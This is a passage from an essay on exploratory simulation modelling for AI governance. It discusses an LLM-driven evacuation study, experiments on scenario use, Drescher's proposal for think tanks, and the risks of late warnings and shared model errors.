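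In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) studied how planners use a simulation while it is running. They simulated 12,278 people evacuating a university commencement, with a language model making their decisions. Five emergency-preparedness professionals tried it on three disasters. They could move exits, change announcements, ask a simulated person why she ran in a particular direction, and compare different versions of events.

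The professionals used the system to branch and compare rather than to grade a finished plan, and they found previously unnoticed weaknesses in their planning. They also argued from individual cases as well as totals. This suggests presenting a box with one or two complete runs from it, so readers can follow how the conditions led to the outcome. But with five users and no comparison group, the study can't show that their plans improved.

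During the design work, planners also pointed out that if results take hours, they arrive after the group has gone home. A large ensemble from the AI Futures Model takes hours to run on one processor, so an analyst would need to prepare it before the meeting. During the meeting, she could still change the outcome threshold, rerun PRIM or reweight the cases.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI policy

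In the fishery experiment, the researchers knew which strategies were robust because they had designed them. Nobody knows this for AI policies. A policy that holds up across an ensemble of simulated AI futures may still fail because the model leaves something out, and an experiment that scores people's choices with the same model can't detect this.

Participants in the fishery experiment also had no voters, allies or competitors to deal with. An official who favours inspections of AI companies has to bargain with people who want something else, and the companies can change their behaviour in response. Her choice may depend more on those people than on how an analyst displays uncertainty. She may also have to invent the policy, which the experiment didn't test because participants picked from 18 options.

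Parker wrote that such experiments are rare partly because few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and their work is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Experiments are also scarce in scenario planning generally. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cites a count of 23 distinct approaches to creating scenarios and argues that the field needs more experiments to improve its empirical basis.

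The closest work on AI policy addresses somewhat different questions. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite scenarios and evaluate them at scale. This could help compare policies, but a model's evaluation of a scenario isn't evidence that officials would make better decisions after reading it. Girven describes RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, in which participants rehearse AI crises, as a way to learn where experts agree and how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. Unless participants are randomly assigned to different kinds of support, such exercises can't separate the effect of a scenario from the effect of the discussion around it.

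A direct test would randomly assign policy staff to receive a PRIM box, a written story or a probability forecast, all drawn from the same AI model, and ask them to choose among policies. Researchers could then score the choices using a second model with different equations. They would need about 93 people in each group, or about 280 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of robust choices at the usual 5% significance level. It would be hard to recruit that many senior officials. Junior staff and students would be easier to recruit, but they might not respond like the people who make the decisions.

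### The case for exploratory models in AI governance

Several writers want AI governance to adopt these methods without waiting for such a test. *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a 2023 post based on a talk for policy researchers, proposes simulating society and technology across many possible futures to find policies that do well on several objectives at once. A follow-up post the same year applied this to AI, with governments, companies and users as separate simulated agents. Its author offered two examples, fairness in AI systems and existential risk, as rough sketches.

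The first post claims that deep uncertainty makes expected-utility reasoning virtually useless. That seems too strong, because people given forecasts in the fishery experiment found high-value strategies as often as people given scenarios. One reader objected that the choice of scenarios was arbitrary. The post's author accepted the objection but replied that methods exist for finding relevant scenarios, and that using them with some judgement would still be better than current practice. The reply is reasonable, but a method such as PRIM can only search the inputs and ranges that somebody has already chosen.

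Drescher (2026) makes a more practical proposal in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, arguing that existing AI scenarios are mostly strategic and illustrative. The paper distinguishes three levels of planning: strategic, operational and tactical. A strategic conclusion might be that openly released models make misuse easier. An operational plan might be for a government to buy spare chip-making machines in case an attack damages the main manufacturer. A tactical plan might be for a think tank to bring a prepared policy to officials it already knows within two days of the start of a siege of Taiwan, with a different version for each American party.

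Drescher had not seen computational exploratory modelling in AI governance, or any modelling at the operational and tactical levels. This is one author's impression, not a survey, and large-scale simulations of AI policies have begun to appear. But it is consistent with the lack of published scenario discovery on AI takeoff models. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) independently calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and values it for revealing unintended consequences rather than for prediction.

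The proposal is for an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks would adapt the model to their own plans, or could have a consultancy do it. PRIM would isolate the futures in which a plan fails. The think tank would then choose *signposts*, observable signs that one of those futures is approaching, and prepare a response to each.

### Limited capacity, late warnings and shared errors

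Drescher's first concern is whether think tanks have the capacity to use such a system. They are often small and busy, and someone has to learn the software, question the model and keep it up to date. Drescher advises anyone who takes up the idea to check first that there is real demand. That seems right, since the software is probably the easier part.

Signposts are also hard to choose because they have to appear early enough to be useful without setting off too many false alarms. Suppose a crisis begins in 2% of quarters, and a signpost appears before 80% of crises but also in 10% of quarters when no crisis follows. In the terms used for boxes, its coverage is 80% but its density is only 14%. About six out of seven warnings are false, so a think tank would have to prepare for many crises that never happen. In AI, companies and governments may also keep the most informative signs secret,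 so the warning might come only when it is already time to act.

The most important objection is that groups using versions of the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose five think tanks work separately and each has a 20% chance of being unprepared for some shock. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are unprepared is 1 in 3,125. Now suppose a shared model halves each group's chance to 10%, but they all fail together. Fewer groups are unprepared on average, but the chance that all five are unprepared rises to 1 in 10. The shared model therefore makes things worse if one well-prepared group is enough to get a good policy to the government in time.

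Drescher thinks the benefits outweigh this risk and suggests that think tanks coordinate explicitly. Coordination would help if they used it to prepare for different futures, but it wouldn't correct an error in the equations. Drescher also doubts that a flaw could lead to catastrophically bad advice without looking suspicious to policy experts. The evacuation study gives some reason to worry that experts could miss such a flaw. When the simulated crowd behaved unexpectedly, the planners re-examined their own assumptions. That is often the right response, but it may lead experts to mistake a fault in the model for an insight.

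Groups could reduce the risk by sharing the software that runs and searches an ensemble while writing their own equations and choosing their own input ranges. This would take more work than adapting one model, and they would still read much of the same research, but they might at least notice when a box appears in one group's model but not another's.
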